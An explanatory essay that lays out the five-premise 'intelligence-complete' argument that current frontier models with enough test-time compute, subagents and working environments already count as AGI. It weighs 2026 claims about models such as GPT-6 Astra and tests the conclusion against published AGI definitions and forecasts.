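# Whether a frontier model with enough test-time compute counts as AGI: the "intelligence-complete" argument

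## The argument in five premises

The "intelligence-complete" argument is that artificial general intelligence (AGI) already exists. According to this argument, a current frontier model (one of the most capable language models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra) could perform the tasks of any knowledge worker if it had enough computing time, enough copies of itself to share the work and suitable surroundings. Anything that could do that is generally intelligent, so the model would therefore be AGI now, however expensive or clumsy it may be in everyday use. AGI has no agreed definition, and people who disagree about whether it has arrived often mean different things by the term. Their definitions share the idea of a machine whose abilities are about as broad as a person's.

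To close a firm's books at the end of the month, an accountant spends several days matching bank statements against the ledger, chasing missing invoices, recording costs the firm has run up but not yet paid, and working out why travel spending doubled. The accountant then gives the finance director the figures with explanations. Suppose the firm hands this whole job to a model. The model gets logins to the accounting system and the company's email, a compute budget hundreds of times that of an ordinary chat, and permission to start as many copies of itself as it likes. One copy plans the work, thirty others reconcile one account each, and a few more only look for mistakes. The argument requires only that the books could come out right.

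The close is knowledge work, meaning paid work whose inputs and outputs can pass through a computer. The large budget pays for test-time compute, the computation a model uses after training, in the form of longer reasoning, more attempts or more agents. Each of the thirty copies is a subagent, a separate run of a model that takes on part of another run's task. They all run inside a harness, the software that gives a model tools, stores its notes and selects its input at each step. "Environment" has two meanings here. A working environment is the files, tools, accounts and people that a model can reach during a task, such as the ledger, the inbox and the finance director. A training environment is a simulated task with a scoring rule. Developers use it for reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to strengthen behaviour that scores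 well.

With these terms the argument has five premises:

- Premise 1 (parts): The model can do every small piece of knowledge work at least some of the time.
- Premise 2 (compute): More test-time compute turns occasional success into dependable success.
- Premise 3 (division): Subagents can divide any knowledge worker's job into such pieces and put the results back together.
- Premise 4 (environments): The model's environment can supply whatever else the model lacks.
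- Premise 5 (definition): A system that could do any knowledge worker's tasks under these conditions is AGI.

The first four premises together imply that a current model could do any knowledge worker's tasks. Premise 5 turns that into a claim about AGI. Compute helps make premise 2 true, subagents help with premise 3, and environments help with premise 4. None of them helps with premise 1, which depends on what the model learned in training, or with premise 5, which is about what "AGI" means.

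The premises depend on one another. Premise 2 doesn't help with a piece the model has no chance of completing, so premise 1 has to hold for every piece, including the dull and unusual ones. Premise 3 adds more pieces, because the model must also decide how to split the close and notice when two reconciled accounts contradict each other. If the planning copy misunderstands the job, all thirty subagents will work from the wrong plan.

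Premise 4 is the hardest to pin down, because the working environment includes people, and a patient enough person can supply almost anything. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports that the economist Basil Halperin asked GPT-5.6, an earlier OpenAI model, to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It did so, but he had to sit "babysitting it for three hours". If the finance director may step in whenever the task gets hard, premise 4 is true but uninteresting. The premise should therefore allow the environment to supply information, tools and the ordinary help that an employee gets, but not the competence in question.

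The other problem is that "environment" can mean either the systems a model is given access to or the simulated tasks it is trained on. Giving a model a login to the ledger doesn't change the model, but reinforcement learning on ten thousand simulated closes changes its weights. Someone who relies on training environments is therefore arguing that developers could build a model able to do the job, which is a weaker claim than that the present model is already AGI.

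### The likeness to "Turing-complete"

The word "complete" recalls the computer science term "Turing-complete". A system is Turing-complete, after a 1936 paper by Alan Turing, if it can simulate any other computing device and so run any algorithm. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this may take infinite time and memory, and that most general-purpose programming languages qualify. A 1980s home computer with unlimited memory would also qualify, though it would be too slow to be practical for rendering a film. Turing-completeness concerns what a system can do at all, regardless of speed and cost. Similarly, a model that took until December to close January's books correctly, and cost more than the accountant's yearly salary, would still support the intelligence-complete argument.

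Turing-completeness alone does not establish any of the premises. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) offers a proof that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro is Turing-complete, but so are ordinary programming languages, including those used to write payroll software.

The analogy with Turing-completeness is also loose, because Turing-completeness has an exact definition that a system can be proved to meet, and intelligence has no equivalent. An earlier forum essay, *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, uses the same analogy to make a threshold plausible, on the grounds that a system just short of universality is qualitatively weaker than one that reaches it, and general intelligence might work the same way. But the line is sharp in computer science because the formal definition involves unlimited memory and time. Actual minds and models have finite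 amounts of both, and much of what they can do varies with the amount. That looks more like a scale than a threshold, so the argument depends heavily on how much compute counts as "enough".

The phrase "intelligence-complete" comes from informal discussion and has no known author in this sense. It is easy to confuse with "AI-complete", an older term that Fanya Montalvo coined by analogy with the computer science notion of NP-completeness. A problem is AI-complete if solving it would take general intelligence. "Intelligence-complete" describes a system that could solve such problems.

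### Who has said that AGI is here

Such claims are older than 2026. When OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen suggested that he had seen AGI, and Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at work, called o3 a "jagged" AGI, with very uneven abilities. Normal Tech's *AGI is not a milestone* replied that such declarations have no practical consequences, partly because a system's effects depend on the environments people deploy it in. The declarations still multiplied in 2026, but none of the prominent ones contains all five premises.

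*AGI is Here* (2026), a LessWrong forum post from February, comes closest to making the whole argument. Its author asks what he would have expected of AGI in 2018 and lists four abilities: novel reasoning, planning, achieving goals, and enough flexibility to "meaningfully attempt most tasks a human can". He thinks that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, both then about two weeks old, clearly have the first three. The fourth is open to doubt because neither can make a peanut butter sandwich, but he attributes this to their harnesses. He is confident that the same models could do it given a few weeks and some advances in robotics, "perhaps at the cost of millions of tokens" (tokens are the fragments of text that models process). This combines premises 4 and 5 with a weak form of premise 1, which has "most" in place of "every". Counting advances in robotics as part of the harness stretches the term.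 The post mentions compute only as an expense and does not discuss dividing work among subagents. The author calls the result "minimum viable AGI" and leaves continual learning, lasting improvement from experience after deployment, to a fuller version. His evidence is mostly his own experience of delegating code, and he says in the comments that he was not attempting a rigorous argument.

The replies are more useful than the post. One commenter grants that Opus 4.6 in a good coding harness has "some kind of 'complete stack'", a full set of the skills needed to plan and carry out work, but only in some domains, and not the same ones as people. The commenter gives "navigating abstract domains with bad feedback loops" as an example of a gap, and would bet against the model outside code and mathematics. This directly denies premise 1. (Explaining why travel spending doubled is arguably such work,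 because a plausible wrong answer may never be discovered.) Another comment describes something like premise 3, with one agent that plans and oversees, another that watches for loops, and others that start and stop as needed. A third reply calls AGI "latent" rather than "here", because no present model deserves the name, but a good enough harness around present models might produce something that does. That commenter accepts much of premises 1 to 4 but rejects premise 5, so agreement about what the models can do would not settle the argument.

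Investors have put more weight on time. In *2026: This is AGI*, Pat Grady and Sonya Huang of the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital define AGI as "the ability to figure things out". They divide it into knowledge from pre-training, reasoning from inference-time compute (another name for test-time compute) and iteration by agents that work for long stretches. Their main example is an agent's search for a developer relations lead. The agent starts with job titles, finds them uninformative, turns to conference talks, checks which speakers have a real following online, and drafts an email to one candidate, all in 31 minutes. Their account covers premise 2 and part of premise 4, since they credit harnesses with handing over and compacting a model's memory. For breadth, they list products that work as specialists in law, medicine, recruiting and other fields, which is weaker evidence for premise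 1 than a single system doing all of them. They mention multi-agent systems, but in the workplace they foresee, a person manages the team of agents, so their account lacks premise 3 in the form the argument needs.

Sequoia also concedes that agents lose context and sometimes head confidently in the wrong direction, and it estimates that they can work reliably for about 30 minutes. Within weeks, a sceptic in the LessWrong thread was using a figure of about twelve hours of human work, calculated differently, and still thought it far too short for an agent to replace a remote worker.

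Sequoia's definition is vague, but Miessler (2026) gives a specific one in *I Think AGI Just Happened*. Writing in July in response to an Anthropic product named Claude Tag, he defined AGI as "An AI system that can replace an average knowledge worker." He considers this a demanding test because even a basic job contains dozens or hundreds of "random mini-tasks" in a day or week. His definition is close to premise 5, though "average" is a weaker requirement than "any". The mini-tasks also resemble premise 3, but Miessler uses them to show how much generality a job requires. This doesn't imply that a job is only the sum of its mini-tasks, and premise 3 depends on something close to that claim.

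Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has said the most in favour of premise 4. In the spring he was still forecasting AGI. *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we’re to AGI* (Buntz, 2026) quotes him as "70 to 80% there" and expecting, within a couple of years, a jagged AGI with a floor that covers almost any intellectual task done on a computer. That would be close to premise 1, but at a later date. He also told Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that text models were "going to go to AGI", while admitting that OpenAI lacked the compute for even its two top priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems. Premise 2 may hold in principle but still be limited by that shortage.

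By September, Brockman was speaking of AGI in the present tense. "Welcome to the AGI era," he told reporters at the launch of Astra, though Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* also quotes him as saying only that "it might be about this model". He gives his reasons in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He considers it a detail whether a system keeps its memories in its weights or in a written scratchpad, and he is surprised by how far the scratchpad has gone. He describes Astra's use of screen, keyboard and mouse as "almost this universal connector", because earlier models could not reach software that lacked an interface for other programs. Both points support premise 4. He adds that firms still need guardrails and oversight around such agents. He does not argue in the interview that subagents can break down any job, and on premise 5 he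 predicts only that the previous model, Astra or the next one will cross "most people's AGI threshold". Days before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term".

In a *Nature* comment early in the year, four scholars at the University of California San Diego, including Leon Bergen and David Danks, reached the conclusion without relying on any of the three resources. They hold that current language models already constitute AGI by reasonable standards, as Johnson reported for the university. They start by defining AGI as a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", a definition quoted in Tree of Woe's *Well, That Happened Fast*. They therefore need only versions of premises 1 and 5. They deny that intelligence requires autonomy and compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when someone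 asked. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* objects that they give this point far too little argument. An oracle may well be intelligent, but the month-end close requires a system that can keep working for days and determine what to ask next, so their argument supports weaker conclusions about work than premises 2 to 4 would if they were true.

The bluntest declaration is also the least supported. On 6 September Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived", and credited Astra. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that he gave no definition, that Nvidia sold the chips that trained the model, and that it had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February. In March he had offered a test, the ability to create a $1 billion company, but Roytburg found no mention of it in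 the September post. Between the two statements, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, he told investors that the milestone was senseless and that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks, which drops the "general" from the term. His commercial interest does not make him wrong, but he asserts the conclusion without any of the premises, so there is no argument to check.

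The research firm Forrester does give criteria: learning new skills, collaborating, and building software tools. It published them in August 2025, so it did not fit them to Astra. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports that Astra meets two of the three only barely. Astra wrote its own code libraries while solving unfamiliar games, but what it learned "dies with the run", and it needed a special memory harness from OpenAI to learn even that. Collaboration is "the thin leg". Forrester's argument therefore uses a partial version of premise 4 and a very generous version of premise 5. Its first stage of AGI requires only effective action "within a specific domain" under close supervision, which fits poorly with its own definition of AGI as software that pursues goals across domains. That standard is also low, since an accountant who could close the books only under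 close supervision would be a trainee. The verdict does not depend on premises 1 and 3, and it hardly depends on premise 2.

Mollick's later view is more cautious than any of these. After trying Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, he concludes in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that it is "almost" AGI. He defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. He had the model write an entrepreneurship paper while other agents criticised it. The paper reached 182 pages because the model added a new analysis after each criticism and never cut anything. More agents and more compute improved the work, but the model still lacked the judgement to stop. Mollick also says that his definition excludes most actual jobs, because they involve more than using a computer.

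## Which definitions of AGI the conclusion would satisfy

If the first four premises are true, a current model with a large compute budget, subagents and a good working environment closes the accountant's books correctly every month and could do any other knowledge worker's job, though it may be late and extremely expensive. Premise 5 can still be false, because whether this system is AGI depends on the definition. The published definitions differ mainly in whether they count what a system can do or what it can learn, whether they limit its cost or time, and whether it has to work on its own.

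The conclusion would have trouble satisfying even the earliest definitions of AGI. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who wrote of systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". A model that takes until December to close January's books does not meet the speed criterion. Shane Legg independently coined the term in 2001 for a book that Ben Goertzel was preparing. The book described systems with "autonomous self-control" that could learn to solve problems unknown at the time of their creation. Under premise 4, the environment would have to supply that learning.

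### Definitions by the work a system can do

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Most" is weaker than the "any" in premise 3, which helps the argument. But the Charter doesn't restrict work to what can pass through a computer, and it doesn't specify whether to count work by wages, hours or occupations, so it is unclear whether knowledge work alone would be enough. "Outperform" is also stronger than "do". An accountant who delivers accurate books months late has not outperformed one who delivers them on time. A defender of the argument can reply that the Charter sets no explicit limit on cost or time and that "outperform" refers only to quality.

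"Highly autonomous" is harder to satisfy. The strict form of premise 4 allows the model only the ordinary help an employee gets, so a system that met it would be about as autonomous as the accountant, who also works on assigned tasks. If the phrase means choosing one's own goals, the premises don't establish that the model would do so. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) identifies a general weakness of performance-based definitions: their wording doesn't specify whether "elicited performance", meaning what a system does after people have set it up to do well, is enough, although in practice people count it. The model's performance with its budget, subagents and harness is elicited in this sense.

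OpenAI now puts less weight on the term "AGI" than it did in its 2018 Charter. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles Altman published this year are less about a future AGI and more about the present.

In 2005, Nils Nilsson, a founder of AI research, proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) quotes two versions. In the first, AI programs "must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans". The second tests only "whether or not we have the capability to automate" those jobs. Neither version limits how much the automation can cost, and the second suits the intelligence-complete argument because a job can count even if nobody has automated it.

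Nilsson's test also included physical work, however. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reproduces his sample of 22 jobs, which includes a paralegal, a proofreader and a financial examiner, but also a dishwasher, a roofer's helper, a home health aide and several other workers whose jobs are mainly physical. He wanted to measure progress by the fraction of jobs that machines could perform acceptably. The system in the argument would be able to perform a substantial fraction of them, but far from all.

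Nilsson also wanted such a system to be teachable. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) quotes his call for systems that "can learn and be taught to perform any of the thousands of jobs" people do. This was advice on what to build, and the employment test itself counts only the jobs a system can do. The advice still matters for premise 4, because a firm teaches an employee by explaining things, whereas a training environment changes a model's weights. The paper says engineers would have to reprogram IBM's quiz-playing system Watson substantially to move it into insurance, and it compares this to performing brain surgery on a person before each new kind of task. If a model needs reinforcement learning on ten thousand simulated closes before it can do a real one, its training resembles the reprogramming more than it resembles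 teaching an employee.

The definition closest to premise 5 is Scott Alexander's. In *My AI Opinions*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he defines AGI as "AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge work jobs". A system that could do any such job would easily meet this definition. It sets no limit on cost and no separate condition about autonomy, though a system would need considerable autonomy to do whole jobs. Alexander also defines a "diffusion gap", the time between AI that could do 90% of these jobs and AI that actually does half of them, and he includes onboarding and training for specific uses in that gap. A system can therefore be AGI by his definition before anyone has fitted it to a particular firm, which makes premise 4 easier to defend.

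Alexander nevertheless does not think AGI has arrived. He writes that AI is already "smart" enough in a certain sense, but that it is confused, lacks initiative and awareness of its situation, and tends to make things up. He accepts something very like premise 5, so he must disagree with at least one of premises 1 to 4.

Commenters on Astral Codex Ten questioned the 90% figure. One asked whether it counts individual positions or types of job. Another expected the remaining 10% to contain bottlenecks that would become more valuable, and a third concluded that only 100% would be meaningful. The intelligence-complete argument avoids these objections because its conclusion covers every job, but that also makes its premises harder to establish.

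Google DeepMind's levels of AGI, which Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023, rate systems on two scales, performance and generality, instead of setting a single threshold. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes the definitions. Performance is "the depth of an AI system's capabilities" compared with people on a given task, and generality is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a chosen level of performance. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists thresholds at the 50th percentile of skilled adults for a "Competent" system, the 90th for an "Expert" one and the 99th for the level above that. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) explains that Competent AGI has to reach its threshold on most tasks, and that systems of about 2024 had reached only "Emerging AGI", the level below.

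If premises 1 to 4 are true, the model is at least Competent at work on a computer under the scheme in "Levels of AGI". The scheme doesn't require physical abilities, and it grades results regardless of how a system gets them, so retries and subagents are allowed. The premises don't determine the exact level. A model that could do each job acceptably would be Competent, while one that could match the best accountants would be at the 99th percentile. The choice of tasks also matters, because doing familiar jobs doesn't test whether a model can learn an unfamiliar skill from scratch.

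Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the 2023 levels treat a system as either narrow or general, and they propose five degrees of breadth. If premise 1 held for most pieces of knowledge work but not all, the intelligence-complete argument would fail as stated, but the model would still fall somewhere on their scale.

The *Nature* comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks gives the most permissive of these definitions. It requires a system to do almost all human cognitive tasks, but not to be autonomous or learn efficiently. In a passage that a reader quotes on Daily Nous, they argue that a chess master who took ten years to achieve mastery is as good a player as one who took a year. They also think that any exact threshold for general intelligence would be arbitrary. The system in the argument would meet their definition, but on their view an ordinary chatbot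 already does.

An objection by the philosopher Tim Maudlin in the Daily Nous discussion applies with more force to the intelligence-complete argument than to the comment itself. He points out that a large enough look-up table, with a stored answer for every possible input, could handle any task done through a keyboard, and nobody would call it intelligent. People used to reply that such a table would be larger than the visible universe. Maudlin accepts this but considers it irrelevant to whether good output is enough to make something intelligent. Someone who relies on "enough" resources without setting an upper limit can hardly object to the table's size.

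Kenny Easwaran, also a philosopher, suggests that on a natural reading, intelligence is behaviour that suits the circumstances, which includes being fast enough. A universal Turing machine usually runs an algorithm much more slowly than the machine it imitates, and "this could well mean that it is much less intelligent". So even if a model were universal in the relevant sense, it might not be intelligent.

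### Definitions by ability and by learning

Other definitions are based on the abilities behind the finished work rather than the work itself. In March 2026 Burnell and colleagues, writing for Google DeepMind, divided general intelligence into ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. They propose giving the same private tasks for each faculty, under the same conditions, to the system and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The resulting profile shows what share of the sample the system outperforms in each faculty.

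Burnell and colleagues do not count any profile as AGI automatically, and they want further scrutiny even of a system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties. They do expect a system with a serious weakness in any faculty to fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. If that is right, a system that could do every knowledge job probably has no serious weakness in the faculties those jobs use. This inference is less secure because the system might have found a way around a weakness, which is partly why the proposed tests isolate each faculty.

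Much depends on what the testers include in the system. Burnell and colleagues would test a model with its built-in tools, because a bare model is hard to isolate and doesn't represent what people use. This choice favours premises 3 and 4. They acknowledge that a model's apparent intelligence then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. They would also measure speed alongside the ten faculties, so a slow system could do well on all ten and still look poor overall. For now the argument can't establish its conclusion under this definition, partly because few good tests exist. In March they found large gaps in the benchmarks for learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition.

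*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets a pass mark of 100% on tests adapted from those psychologists use on people. It says an AGI must "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The AGI score is the sum of the scores in ten domains, each worth 10 points: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. Each domain's points are divided among narrower abilities. In long-term memory storage, for example, 4 points are for associations, 3 for the gist of stories and events, and 3 for exact recall.

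GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, with zero in four domains. GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. It got all 10 points in reading and writing and in mathematics, 9 in knowledge, 7 in reasoning, 6 in auditory processing, 4 each in working memory, memory retrieval and visual processing, 3 in speed, and 0 in memory storage. Both models are old, so their totals are a poor guide to Astra, but the scoring method has not changed. Each domain adds at most 10 points to the total, so strength in one cannot make up for weakness in another. A system with full marks in every other domain but zero in memory storage would score 90% and would not be AGI.

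The intelligence-complete system has two problems under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues. Long reasoning is a handicap in the speed domain, which includes reaction time and timed simple arithmetic. Hendrycks and colleagues also want to detect underlying abilities, and they worry that broader tasks let a system succeed through "compensatory strategies". For example, one of their items for memory storage is, "Please format the Balance Sheet to match the new standard discussed this week." A model may do this well by looking up the standard in its notes, but the item is meant to test whether the model stored what it learned.

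"A Definition of AGI" distinguishes "human-level AI", which it aims to measure, from "economy-level AI", and it leaves out specialised know-how of economic value. A system could therefore succeed at every knowledge job and still score below 100%. It could also score 100% without being able to close a company's books, since a well-educated adult who has never studied accounting couldn't either.

Someone could reasonably object to giving each domain 10 points, since this makes hearing count as much as reasoning. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* makes a broader objection. It defines general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and says that any reduction of this ability to a single number would be arbitrary. On this view, a model's failure at an obvious task does not by itself show that it lacks general intelligence, which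 helps the argument. But excellent results on one kind of task don't show broad ability either, so premise 1 would need evidence from every kind of work.

François Chollet's 2019 definition is the least favourable to the conclusion. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) quotes it as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", with respect to priors (what is built into the system), experience (the practice it has had) and generalisation difficulty (how far the tasks differ from anything it has met). Suppose that two systems close the books equally well, but one practised on ten thousand simulated closes and the other learned in three months on the job. If they began with similar priors, the second is more intelligent by this definition. Premises 1 to 4 concern only the quality of a system's work, so they do not establish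 whether it meets the definition.

The *Nature* comment's chess master example contradicts Chollet's definition. The example is persuasive because the rules of chess stay the same, so once someone has learned them, it hardly matters how long that took. Knowledge work is less stable. Firms change their software and governments change their tax rules, and an accountant who needed ten years to absorb each change would soon be useless. If "any knowledge worker's tasks" includes next year's tasks, some of the learning that Chollet's definition requires becomes part of the job. A defender of the argument then can't dismiss learning as a requirement of someone else's definition, because premise 4 has to supply it.

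Learning was also a standard requirement in older writing on AGI. Adams and colleagues list provisional requirements, adapted from work by Laird and Wray, including incremental learning and the ability to take on new tasks without reprogramming. They also specify that an agent's computational resources "are limited". Goertzel includes the same limit in his definition, which MIRI quotes as "the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments using limited computational resources". He does not say how limited the resources must be, but anyone whose argument depends on "enough" compute would have to specify that.

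| Definition | Performance or learning? | Limit on cost or time? | Autonomy required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | Performance | None stated, though "outperform" may imply one | Yes, to a high degree |
| Nilsson's employment test, 2005 | Performance, though he also wanted systems that people could teach | No | Not stated, but whole jobs need some |
| Alexander's 90% of knowledge work jobs | Performance | No | Not stated, but whole jobs need some |
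| Google DeepMind's levels, 2023 | Mainly performance | Not in the thresholds | Not in the two scales |
| Google DeepMind's ten faculties, 2026 | Both, with learning as one faculty | No limit, but testers measure speed | No |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025 | Both, with memory storage as one domain | No cost limit, but speed is a tenth of the score | No |
| Chollet, 2019 | Learning | No fixed limit, but more practice means less intelligence | No |
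| The *Nature* comment, 2026 | Performance | No | No |

The conclusion would satisfy Alexander's definition, the *Nature* comment's and, for work on a computer, DeepMind's 2023 levels. All three are based on performance and set no limit on cost. The conclusion would satisfy Nilsson's test only in part, because that test includes physical jobs. Whether it would satisfy OpenAI's Charter depends on what "outperform" and "highly autonomous" mean. The argument does not show that a model has all ten faculties, nor does it establish AGI as either Hendrycks and colleagues or Chollet define it.

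A "no" in the cost column doesn't necessarily mean that someone decided cost was irrelevant. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out that "human-level" comes with no fixed resource budget against which to judge performance. People who compare a machine with a human worker usually have a human amount of time and money in mind, and before test-time compute became so important there was little reason to write it down. The argument therefore benefits partly from an omission. (The economist Pascual Restrepo is an exception, since he defines AGI by the work that compute makes feasible.)

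*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* gives a good practical defence of defining AGI by performance, which is that if a system produces expert work across a wide range of paid jobs, insisting on a further criterion looks like metaphysics. But the paper considers the decisive weakness of such definitions to be that whoever claims a system is AGI can also choose the tasks. Premise 1 avoids this problem in principle because it covers all knowledge work. In practice nobody can test all of it, so evidence for the premise will come from tasks that somebody selected.

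Past tests are also a reason for caution. MIRI recalls that Newell and colleagues wrote in 1958 that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect, and that I. J. Good still considered grandmaster chess a good signpost in 1976. Machines then surpassed the best players without becoming general. Similarly, Google built self-driving cars partly by mapping nearly every road in advance. Doing all knowledge work is a far broader test than chess, so it would be harder to pass with a special trick, but a harness built for one job could still be such a trick.

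### The AGI Society's comparison

In *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*, dated 10 September 2026, four days after Huang's announcement, the AGI Society tried to check the claims about Astra against existing tests. The report notes that neither Huang nor Brockman had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists. It therefore covers many proposals, including the Turing test, Nilsson's employment test, DeepMind's levels and a test in which a robot makes coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen.

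The list also includes ten tasks that Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, devised with Miles Brundage. They regard success on at least eight as strong evidence of generality. Marcus had earlier defined AGI as flexible and general intelligence with "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence", according to *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. Premise 2 is essential to meeting this definition because occasional success would not be enough.

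Astra's scores vary widely. The AGI Society lists OpenAI's own figures of 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (a set of very hard mathematics problems), 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench. It also includes ARC Prize's results for learning unfamiliar games, which ARC Prize warns are not proof of AGI. Astra has not been tested directly on several other proposed dimensions of general intelligence. For the Turing test, for example, the comparison relies on evidence from earlier GPT models.

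These results are evidence against the claim that Astra is already dependable at everything, but they don't refute premises 1 and 2. A system that scores 41.4% at one compute budget might score higher at a much larger one, or it might never get much above 41.4%. The comparison is more useful for deciding which system should get the credit. OpenAI had just announced a proposed proof of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, but a more capable internal model had produced it, and Astra had only helped to formalise and verify it. The AGI Society cautions against crediting Astra with abilities that several systems showed between them. This objection doesn't apply to subagents that all run the same model, but it does apply to a harness that calls on a stronger model or a person without disclosure.

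### Two challenges to the question

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, think it matters little which definition of AGI a system satisfies. They contrast AGI with the Manhattan Project, whose success was unmistakable because a nuclear explosion is visible and has immediate effects. They see no capability threshold that would mark AGI as clearly.

They illustrate this with a hypothetical successor to OpenAI's o3. It has the same architecture but can always find the web page it needs and can download and run any code. It plays superhuman chess by downloading a chess engine, but it cannot learn a new skill from experience unless its developers retrain it. They say this system is "Arguably, yes" AGI, since it might outperform people at many tasks, but they still expect it to fail badly at many real ones. They explain this by saying that people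 care about AGI because of its effects but have to define it by a system's properties, so anyone who wants the label to track those effects can apply it only in retrospect.

A defender of the intelligence-complete argument can accept most of this. The argument is about what a model could do, so it doesn't require a sudden effect on the economy. Alexander separates capability from economic effect with his diffusion gap. He estimates an even chance that the gap will last less than ten years, and still finds it useful to ask when the capability will arrive. A property can also be real without a sharp threshold. A trainee doesn't become a competent accountant on an exact day, but firms still have to decide whom to trust with the books. The challenge does succeed against anyone who treats the conclusion as big news, because if "AGI" means only that a system could do the work under favourable conditions,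 calling a system AGI tells a firm very little about whether to use that system.

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI researcher Yann LeCun, instead object to the word "general", arguing that human intelligence isn't general in any meaningful way. They argue that evolution specialised people for tasks that mattered to survival, and that people seem general to themselves because they can't see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, for example, is brilliant at chess by human standards but poor compared with an ordinary chess program. They conclude that a definition of generality based on human abilities is inconsistent, and that nothing with finite resources could satisfy a definition that really covers every task.

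Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act intelligently in every computable environment. They hold that a brain is general in the way a Turing machine is, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that even if this is true, people have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny part of all possible problems.

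The intelligence-complete argument's dispute over resources also applies to people. If humans count as general because of what they could do given enough time and memory, it is hard to see why a model should not get the same allowance. If only performance under real constraints counts, then neither humans nor models are general, and the model's cost and delays count against it. The comparison is not fair if the model gets unlimited resources and a human accountant gets only a working week.

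The objection does not affect premises 1 to 4, since knowledge work is a set of human tasks and a system need not be universal to do them. It applies to premise 5, and a defender could answer by dropping "general" and claiming only that the model can do human knowledge work. Goldfeder and colleagues would still want something different, "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do and can also do useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how quickly a system adapts to new tasks. Like Chollet's definition, theirs requires efficient learning, which premises 1 to 4 do not establish.

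### What the choice of definition does to forecasts

Forecasts of AGI also depend heavily on the definition. As of 26 July 2026, the forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus for "weakly general AI" was 23 August 2028, based on about 1,800 forecasters. The forecast for the "first general AI system", a more demanding question, was October 2032, based on about 1,900. Alexander, using his own definition, gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

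*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) uses a much stricter definition, under which AGI must be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert expected this in 2050, and the median superforecaster (a person with an unusually good forecasting record) expected it in 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the expert panel would agree by 2100 that AGI exists, so a forecaster who held both median expert views would give AGI only a 40% chance of arriving by 2050.

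The definition does not explain all of the roughly 22 years between 2028 and 2050, because different people answered the two surveys. Metaculus offers a somewhat cleaner comparison because both of its questions draw on the same site's forecasters, and its more demanding question adds about four years. On the institute's single definition, experts and superforecasters differ by only three years. The remaining gap probably comes partly from the institute's very high standard and partly from who took part, but these figures can't separate the two.

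Alexander's forecast is the most informative for premise 5. A system that satisfied premises 1 to 4 would be AGI by his definition, yet he gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2034. A lenient definition is therefore not enough to show that AGI already exists, because people who accept one can still doubt that current models could do the work.

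## What "could, with enough compute" means

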